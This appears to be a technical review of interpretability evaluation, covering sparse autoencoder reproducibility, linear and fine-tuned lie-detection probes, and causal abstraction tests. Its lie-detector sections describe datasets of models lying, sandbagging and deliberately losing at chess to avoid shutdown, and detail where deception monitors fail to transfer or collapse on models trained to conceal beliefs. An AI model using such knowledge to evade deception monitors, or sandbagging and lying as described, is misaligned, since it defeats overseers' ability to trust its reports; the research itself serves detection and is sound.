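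Stopping training when reconstruction stops improving can make the problem worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 in the first 5% of training, when most of its feature directions were still close to their random starting points. Its final explained variance was 0.86. SAEs with different seeds start from different points, so they would have little in common at this stage. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power was limited, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the similarity between features of SAEs with different seeds was within 1.5% of that expected between random dictionaries.

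Similarity scores need a random baseline because every feature in a large dictionary has a fairly similar partner by chance. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Their loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the average similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. Reproducibility scores can mislead too. When Liu restarted features that had stopped responding, a common training trick, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level without restarts.

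More data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final level with 5 million tokens. Two features counted as the same if they were each other's best match in both the encoder and the decoder, with similarities above 0.7. For BatchTopK, the share of matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, which uses the original sparsity penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%.

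These percentages are hard to interpret without a second SAE trained on the full 500 million tokens. If two fully trained SAEs share only about 30% of their features, as Paulo and Belrose found on another model, 29% may be close to the maximum. Some of the agreement may also come from shared starting weights rather than from learning. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same random weights.

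Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, SAEs trained on more and less data will agree if certain conditions hold. One condition is that only one set of features minimizes the loss. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest that this condition often fails, but in a fairly harmless way. If a model uses a plane of directions, an SAE can describe that plane with many different pairs of axes. SAEs trained with different seeds then learn different axes for the same plane.

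The evidence comes from 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is far more than the 30% overlap on Llama, but the two results are not directly comparable because the GPT-2 SAEs had only about 16,000 features and the matching rule was looser. Most features appeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting them damaged reconstruction and text prediction much less than deleting a quarter as many stable features. Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, those of different SAEs occupied similar regions of the activation space.

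This is good evidence that the unstable features matter less and are not just noise, but it does not show that the stable ones are true. The merged pig direction above lowers the loss whatever the seed, so every SAE could learn it. Reproducibility is a second necessary condition, and Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report it alongside reconstruction.

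### Comparisons with simpler methods

Testing an SAE on a practical task doesn't require knowing which features are true, since the SAE only has to outperform the alternatives. One such task is detecting a concept in a model's activations, where the usual alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expected SAEs to help when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. Averaged over many datasets, classifiers that used SAE features did worse than ordinary classifiers in each of these conditions. The SAE classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and faulty datasets,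 but the team then got similar results with simpler methods. The researchers write in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that they had wanted SAEs to succeed and were repeatedly misled by good results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They add that newer SAE designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but that reconstruction may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about.

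Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety task in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, using test data from a different source than the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team says take little compute and are very effective. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent, but several of these researchers had helped develop SAEs and so had good reason to hope for the opposite result.

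SAE features are also used for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to push its answers toward a concept. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that SAE features steered less well than simple alternatives, such as asking for the concept in the prompt or using the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept.

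Some of this failure came from the labels on the features. *AxBench* used descriptions written by language models to choose a feature for each concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that choosing features with labelled datasets instead made SAEs substantially better at steering, though still not fully competitive with prompting. The features were more useful than *AxBench* had suggested, but finding them required labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

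An SAE with a better interpretability score is not reliably better at steering either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between interpretability and steering performance. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one was better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the team used only the features with the largest effect on the model's next token, steering improved by about half and the correlation disappeared.

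### The case for SAEs

There is still a reasonable defence of SAEs. Poor reconstruction shows that an SAE has left out much of what is in the activations, so reconstruction error is useful for ruling out bad SAEs, though not for confirming good ones. Matryoshka's results suggest that this use is limited, because small differences in reconstruction need not matter. Artificial tests also show that SAEs can recover true features. TopK found nearly all of them in one test, and in Chanin's tests sparse probing scores rose with the similarity between true and learned features, so at least one practical measure responds to real recovery.

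The comparisons with probes and steering also may not test the main attraction of SAEs. These comparisons begin with a concept that researchers have already chosen, often with labelled examples, which suits supervised methods. Wu and colleagues note that SAEs can find candidate directions in unlabelled data, without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues say that they cannot rule out benefits on other tasks.

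Used this way, an SAE produces hypotheses that researchers then have to test by other means. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to respond to a model's reasoning and found that SAEs can favour simple patterns that merely accompany reasoning. Amplifying such features in a small steering experiment hardly changed the model's performance. A feature that seems to detect deception needs similar testing, including on honest texts that use words typical of deception and on deceptive texts that don't. If it passes, the evidence that it detects deception comes from those tests, and the SAE's reconstruction score adds little.

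## Lie-detection probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on

The linear probes that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent are also used as lie detectors. A probe that reads a model's activations could in principle catch false statements that nobody can check. It would have to respond to lying itself rather than to another property that the lies in its training data share, such as their format. Held-out examples from the same dataset share that property too, so a probe that responds only to it can still score almost perfectly on them.

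### How a linear probe works

A linear probe computes a score s from an activation x and turns it into a probability by logistic regression:

s = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here w contains one weight for each number in the activation, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is a lie. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log p for lies and −log(1 − p) for honest answers, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Researchers often first average the activations over all the tokens of an answer.

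The usual evaluation metric is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one, so researchers also report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of honest answers, and measure the share of lies it flags. High recall at a low false-positive rate is harder to achieve than a high AUROC. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to 98% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to only 56%.

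Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a detector with that rate and 96% recall flags about ten honest answers for every lie it catches.

### Memorisation and control tasks

Like the flat boundary that can always separate 100 points in 100 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels if the activations have enough dimensions. Suppose there are n examples, each activation has d numbers, d is at least n, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Put the activations in the rows of a matrix X. The equation Xw = t then has a solution for any list of targets t, for example

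w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹t

If t is +1 for examples labelled as lies and −1 for the rest, this probe classifies every training example correctly, even if the labels are random. Many lie-detection datasets are small enough for this to happen. They often have a few hundred examples, while an activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers. Even with twice as many examples as dimensions, a linear probe can fit about half of all possible labellings.

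Held-out examples normally reveal such overfitting, but memorisation can still help a probe if those examples contain the same items as the training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences. A probe could therefore identify a word from the activations and output its usual label, even if the activations contained no information about grammar.

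Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
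|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Like the frozen versions of sparse autoencoders, control tasks show how much of a score a method can get without the property the score is meant to measure.

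*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that memorisation should not always count against a probe, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words. This is fair for parts of speech, which depend heavily on the word. It matters less for lie detection, where a probe has to recognise lies that were not in its training data. A bigger limitation of control tasks is that they only measure memorisation, so a highly selective probe can still have learned the wrong property.

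### A probe trained without labels

Supervised lie detection needs examples where someone knows what the model believes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tries to avoid this requirement with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS is based on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model share.

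For each yes-or-no question q, CCS uses one text x⁺ that answers "Yes" and another x⁻ that answers "No". If p is the probability that a text is true, the two probabilities should add up to 1, and they should not both be near 0.5. CCS therefore minimises the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this objective does not single out truth. Let h(q) be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Both terms of the loss are zero, the first because the probabilities add up to 1 and the second because one of them is always 0. An animal detector thus achieves the lowest possible loss, and the same proof works for any yes-or-no property of the questions. They also prove that for any probe with nonzero loss and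 any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some other probe produces that sorting with exactly the same loss.

The theorems do not prove that training will find these probes, or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, one of which used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, CCS classified the reviews as positive or negative quite accurately. When the team added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many of the 50 training runs the probe perfectly predicted the added word. In another experiment, the prompt gave the opinion of a fictional expert, Alice, and the probe predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review.

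CCS had done well on ordinary prompts because the right answer was the most prominent difference between the texts. A standard method that looks for the most prominent direction and ignores consistency made similar predictions. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain the right answers. The CCS objective did not favor a probe that found them.

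### Apollo Research's deception probes

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a probe trained with labels. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is given the same simple statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to predict from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement. It cannot rely on the statement's wording, which is the same in both cases. Natarajan and colleagues' own version also leaves out the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

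Apollo then tested the probe on more realistic scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B. In some, the model plays a character who has an opportunity to lie. In others, it acts as a trader who has used inside information and must decide whether to admit it. A third group tests sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. These results are much stronger evidence than results on a held-out split of the training data would be, because the probe was trained on simple statements, not on any of these scenarios.

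Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2% but did not affect the AUROC figures.

The probe also sometimes fires on completely honest answers, and it often flags fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues describe a smaller model that told the truth despite playing a role that called for loyalty to a company. A probe trained with Apollo's prompts flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The team suggests that the probe may count an honest answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

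Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a similar possibility on the model Apollo used. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest and had it state either facts or falsehoods, counting the facts as lies because the user expected falsehoods. They also collected sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood transferred well among those kinds and to most of the earlier deception tests, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie.

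### The replication on smaller models

A 2026 replication exactly reproduced Apollo's nine published AUROC values from the released scores. It also trained new probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using Apollo's role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset a probe was trained on, but 0.468 across 30 tests on the other two datasets.

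Probes trained on role-playing did worst on the five sandbagging tests, where they ranked most answers backwards, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Without these tests, their average AUROC is still only about 0.52. Reversing the scores would have raised the five results to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them.

The difference in format may explain part of the failure, since the role-playing examples are free dialogues and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice questions. Even on the 1-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples, which suggests that it was using something simpler than deception.

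The replication does not refute Apollo's result, because it used much smaller models, trained its probes on the scenarios instead of the instruction pairs, and had the small models read lies written by the 70-billion-parameter model. Natarajan and colleagues removed two of these differences by using Apollo's training prompts on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and testing the probe mostly on that model's own answers.

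| Test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's prompts, average of ten deception datasets | 0.689 |
| Apollo's prompts, sandbagging | 0.518 |
| Apollo's prompts, lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 |
| Probes trained and tested on the same dataset, nine of the ten | 0.993 or more |

The original recipe therefore also transferred poorly on this smaller model, and a held-out test would have given no warning.

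Model size probably matters. When Cooney and colleagues told 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie, all four detectors they tested worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the failures Ying and colleagues found were on Apollo's own 70-billion-parameter model.

The reversed ranking may also depend on the details of the set-up. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used Llama-3.1-8B, one of the replication's models, to train a probe on role-playing and test it on sandbagging. The probe's AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They used a later layer and a different set of answers, either of which could explain the gap. A score of 0.606 is still far too low for a useful detector.

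### Fine-tuned lie detectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier, so a more powerful one might transfer better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by training whole language models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In these settings, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly before, agreed with users' mistakes, played chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown, or gave false reasons for their answers.

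The examples were on-policy, meaning the models had produced the lies themselves. Earlier detectors had often been trained on off-policy text, which the models had not written, and this was one possible reason for the detectors' failures.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than a Gemma model given only a good prompt. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

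How well detectors transferred depended mostly on how similar the transcripts looked. A detector trained on models denying one kind of ability also worked on deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Detectors trained only on other types of deception could detect almost no sandbagging.

Larger models often did better without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, given only a prompt, reached 0.98 to 0.99. Models were also better at judging whether "the assistant" had lied than whether they themselves had. The results for large models may be somewhat inflated, because some transcripts included an explicit instruction to lie, which a careful reader would notice. The final labels also came from a language model, GPT-5, so part of the agreement could reflect shared judgement about what counts as a lie. This is less of a concern because GPT-5 had extra information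 about the correct answers.

### Uncertain labels

A lie is usually defined as a false statement by someone who believes otherwise, but researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question in a neutral setting, treated the answer as the model's belief, and then looked for answers under pressure that contradicted it. When GPT-5 reviewed the results, about a quarter of the labels changed, including 46% of those for one variant of sycophancy. Many apparent cases of sycophancy were random changes of answer.

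The review was not fully reliable either. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples checked, but on only seven of ten examples of false reasoning and six of ten involving games.

Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of lies and honest answers, and each label has the same chance ε of being wrong. A detector with a true AUROC of A then has a measured AUROC of

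½ + (1 − 2ε)(A − ½)

Random label errors can't explain why the fine-tuned detectors scored only about 0.75 on new lie types. A perfect detector would score 0.75 if a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the same errors would also have limited the score on the trained types, where the detectors reached 0.95. So no more than about 5% of the labels for the trained types can be random errors.

Systematic errors in the labels are harder to rule out, because a detector can learn them. Hopkins and colleagues give two examples. In one, a star marks the suggested answer, and models pick it but give another reason for their choice. If the model has no access to the real cause, its explanation is wrong but not a lie. In the other, the model plays a company spokesperson and may hold different beliefs while in that role. A detector trained with these responses labelled as lies could learn to recognise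 a starred question or a change of role, score well on similar examples, and fail everywhere else.

Training a model to lie does not solve the problem, because the model may come to believe the false statement or just learn to repeat it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

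They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One of them notes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French. When the user asks about their gender, it denies knowing it. Such reasoning is much better evidence of a lie than a contradiction between two answers. The method is still somewhat circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because they can only confirm a lie if they already have another way of detecting it.

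### Training that improves transfer

Varied training data can make a probe much more robust to changes in style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models as they answered factual questions, either honestly or with instructed lies. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on ordinary text but averaged 0.485 when the model wrote in eight unusual styles, including pirate and Shakespearean. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probe's AUROC on the other four was 0.983.

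This is a real gain on new data, but only the style was new. The lies were still false factual statements that the model was instructed to make. Changing the topic can be an even weaker test. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

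Training on several kinds of lie has given mixed results. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains, it did well on every one, including the two where other probes had failed. This shows that a single direction can separate truth from lies in all the domains tested, but not that it would work on a new one. Ying and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer between tasks. Hopkins and colleagues trained on half of the lie types, which may have been too few.

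Yoo and Skapars tried to remove the parts of the activations that do not transfer. They split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. To see how well this could work, they first chose components using labelled examples from the target dataset. With 8 to 15 components, a probe that learned its weights only from role-playing did almost as well on the harder targets as a probe trained directly on them.

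A developer facing a new kind of lie would not have those labels. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read examples of each component and judge whether it reflected a general feature of deception or only a habit of wording. They kept the 19 highest-rated components. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The method is promising because it used no target data, though they tried it on only one model and one training dataset.

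Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment and bluffing. With the best pair for each dataset, the average AUROC over their ten datasets rose from 0.689 to 0.797. But they chose each pair by its score on that same dataset, so part of the gain comes from selection. On lies about known facts, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. For a dataset of about 200 examples, choosing the best of 16 equally good probes would typically add no more than about 0.07, so most of this 0.323 gain is probably real. A developer would still have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

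In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on lies by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Using a larger probe helped detect types of lies that were missing from the training data, but giving the probe more of the model's internal layers did not always help.

### Tests before deployment

The tests a lie detector must pass depend on how it is used. Cooney and colleagues think a detector could plausibly serve as one of several auditing tools, where even a moderate signal helps, but that current methods are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes.

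For either use, developers can run a leave-one-type-out test. They train the detector on all but one type of lie, test it on the missing type, and repeat this for every type. They should look at the worst result as well as the average, since a good average could hide a complete failure on sandbagging. They also have to choose the layer, the training prompts and the threshold without using data from the missing type, because otherwise that type is no longer held out.

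The test answers should come from the model that the detector will monitor. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to decide which answers an expensive, trusted reviewer should check during training. A probe trained on text from other models flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers at high recall. Testing on on-policy answers would have revealed this failure. Such a test would not be sufficient on its own, because the fine-tuned detectors trained on on-policy lies still failed on new types of lies.

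A probe's false positive rate must be measured separately in each new setting. At 90% recall, a probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers, while probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For 100,000 honest answers, the 14% rate would mean 14,000 unnecessary reviews instead of 300. For a Qwen model, some transferred probes flagged between 43% and 67% of honest answers.

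Small test sets can't confirm a low false-positive rate. A developer would need about 300 honest answers with no false positives to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The insider-trading dataset in the replication had only 80 honest dialogues, so one false positive would put the measured rate above 1%.

Developers should also compare the detector with a language model that only reads the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that such a model would outperform their probes on their benchmark, where the conversation always reveals the lie. A probe is most valuable when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie, so its test set should include such cases.

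Models trained to conceal something are a harder test than models told to lie. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. On their 13 trained models, Apollo's probe and an older detector based on output probabilities both fell to about 0.5. A new probe, trained on activations from conversations that include a follow-up question about lying, reached 0.65. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. This method would be much less useful against a model that left its hidden belief out of its reasoning.

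## Causal explanations scored by the fit they were trained for

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the network uses it. To learn how a network reaches its answers, researchers therefore change its internal state and observe the effect on the output. They sometimes conclude from these experiments that the network implements a particular algorithm, meaning that parts of its internal state have the same causal role as the algorithm's intermediate steps. The theory behind this claim, causal abstraction, could in principle support guarantees about how a model will behave. But the usual test includes a learned component that researchers train to pass that same test.

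### Swapping one intermediate value

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and answers whether (w = x) = (y = z). The right answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. An obvious algorithm computes whether w equals x (L) and whether y equals z (R), then checks whether L and R agree.

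To test whether a part of the network holds L, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input. They then copy that part's activations from the source run into the base run and let the base run finish.

| Run | Items | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, B, C, C | false | true | false |
| Source | D, D, E, F | true | false | false |
| Base with L from the source | A, B, C, C | true | true | true |

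If the part holds L, the answer should change to "true", although the network answers "false" to both inputs without the swap. A part that held only the final answer would fail this test, because copying one "false" over another changes nothing. Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Guessing gives 50% when the two answers are equally common.

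### Distributed alignment search

A network need not keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that answers whether two inputs p and q are both 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying p from the source into the base should change the answer to "true", but copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false". If the researchers first rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88 and the answer is "true".

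In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The hidden state after a swap is

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

where R is the rotation, P₁ selects the coordinates assigned to the variable and P₀ selects the rest. The network stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts R to make the algorithm's predicted answer as likely as possible after each swap. Training thus makes the swaps match the algorithm, and the IIA that researchers report is the share that match.

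On the equality task, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, compared with 0.73 for the best alignment with whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues measured these scores on the data they had used to train the rotation and reported the best of three runs, so the objective and the metric overlapped completely. Ordinary overfitting is still unlikely to explain the result, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles and the team trained it on 640,000 examples. DAS also failed to fit a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first item, for which IIA never exceeded 0.55.

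Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear which variable the network stores. In a second experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a perfect match for an algorithm that stores the relation between the two words. But a further search inside the subspace DAS had found recovered a word's identity with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the model had apparently stored the two words rather than their relation. The same search failed on the equality network, with scores near 0.5. That failure is better evidence that the network had computed equality than its original score of 1.00.

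### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

A rotation is a simple kind of alignment map, the function that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables and back. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

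- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each hidden state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from it. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into a hidden state. It can pick any unused state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. An unused state is always available, because swaps can produce only countably many combinations, while uncountably many hidden states lead to each answer. The map therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only gives each input a distinct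 hidden state and reads out the answer.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers, the usual type of language model, almost surely satisfy the second one if their numbers have unlimited precision. But the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Training might not find that map, and it might not work on new inputs.

The experiments therefore matter as much as the proof. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with a reversible neural network as the map. With rotations, IIA had fallen sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network under study no longer kept the two equalities there. With the more flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also achieved over 80% IIA on a network with random, untrained weights.

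The team then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and which end with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks who is giving and names the other person. A flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on held-out sentences with untrained models, which cannot do the task and which the theorem doesn't cover.

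The flexible maps did not fit the algorithm that stores the first item. IIA stayed near 50%, and did not rise above 55% even on the 1.28 million training examples. When the team used only 1,000 training examples, IIA on those examples exceeded 99%, so the map could memorise a small set of swaps even though it could not fit the algorithm in general.

### What restrictions on the test assume

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, restores some of the test's value. Sutter and colleagues showed this with two algorithms that always give the same answers. One computes "(a and b) or (b and c)" and the other "b and (a or c)", where each letter stands for an equality between two items. They trained one network to follow the first algorithm internally and another to follow the second, so they knew which algorithm was right for each network. In the first network, rotations gave a perfect IIA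 for the first algorithm and about 0.75 for the second. In the second network, they gave a perfect IIA for the second algorithm and about 0.65 for the first. Flexible maps scored nearly the same for both algorithms in each network. This is good evidence that linear maps can tell algorithms apart, though the team had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own neurons, which makes the task easy for a linear map.

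Testing on new inputs helps if they differ enough from the training inputs. In the experiment with untrained language models, the held-out sentences used the same names as the training sentences. The flexible map worked on these sentences in the untrained 410-million-parameter model, but failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names. With the different names, it still scored perfectly on the trained model, and a rotation did reasonably well.

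An untrained network is also a useful null baseline, much like the sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts. Geiger and colleagues ran this check in 2023 and found that DAS could not raise IIA on small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Because even a rotation can raise IIA given enough random structure, the baseline should be the same size as the network under study.

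Each of these restrictions can also reject a correct explanation if its assumption is wrong.

| Restriction | Assumption | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons only | Each variable has its own neurons | The network spreads variables over shared neurons |
| Linear maps only | Each variable has its own linear subspace | The network encodes a variable non-linearly |
| New names or items | The network treats new inputs like familiar ones | The network has a real mechanism that covers only some inputs |
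| Comparison with an untrained network | Training created the algorithm, and both networks are equally easy to fit | Training makes hidden states harder to fit |

The last problem occurred with the two smallest Pythia models, which were harder to align after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that some networks encode information non-linearly, which makes the linear assumption uncertain. They know of no principled way to decide how complex an alignment map may be. Researchers never settled the same question for probes, despite proposals such as control tasks.

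### Linear subspaces that mislead

A linear map can produce the right effect through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a toy network of three hidden neurons. In a version with simple numbers, an input x sets h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so the output always equals h₃.

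With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 3, swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output changes from 1 to 3, as it would if h₃ had been copied from the source. This happens because the difference in h₁ activates the dormant neuron h₂. Researchers can detect this illusion by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeating the swap. Here that leaves only h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

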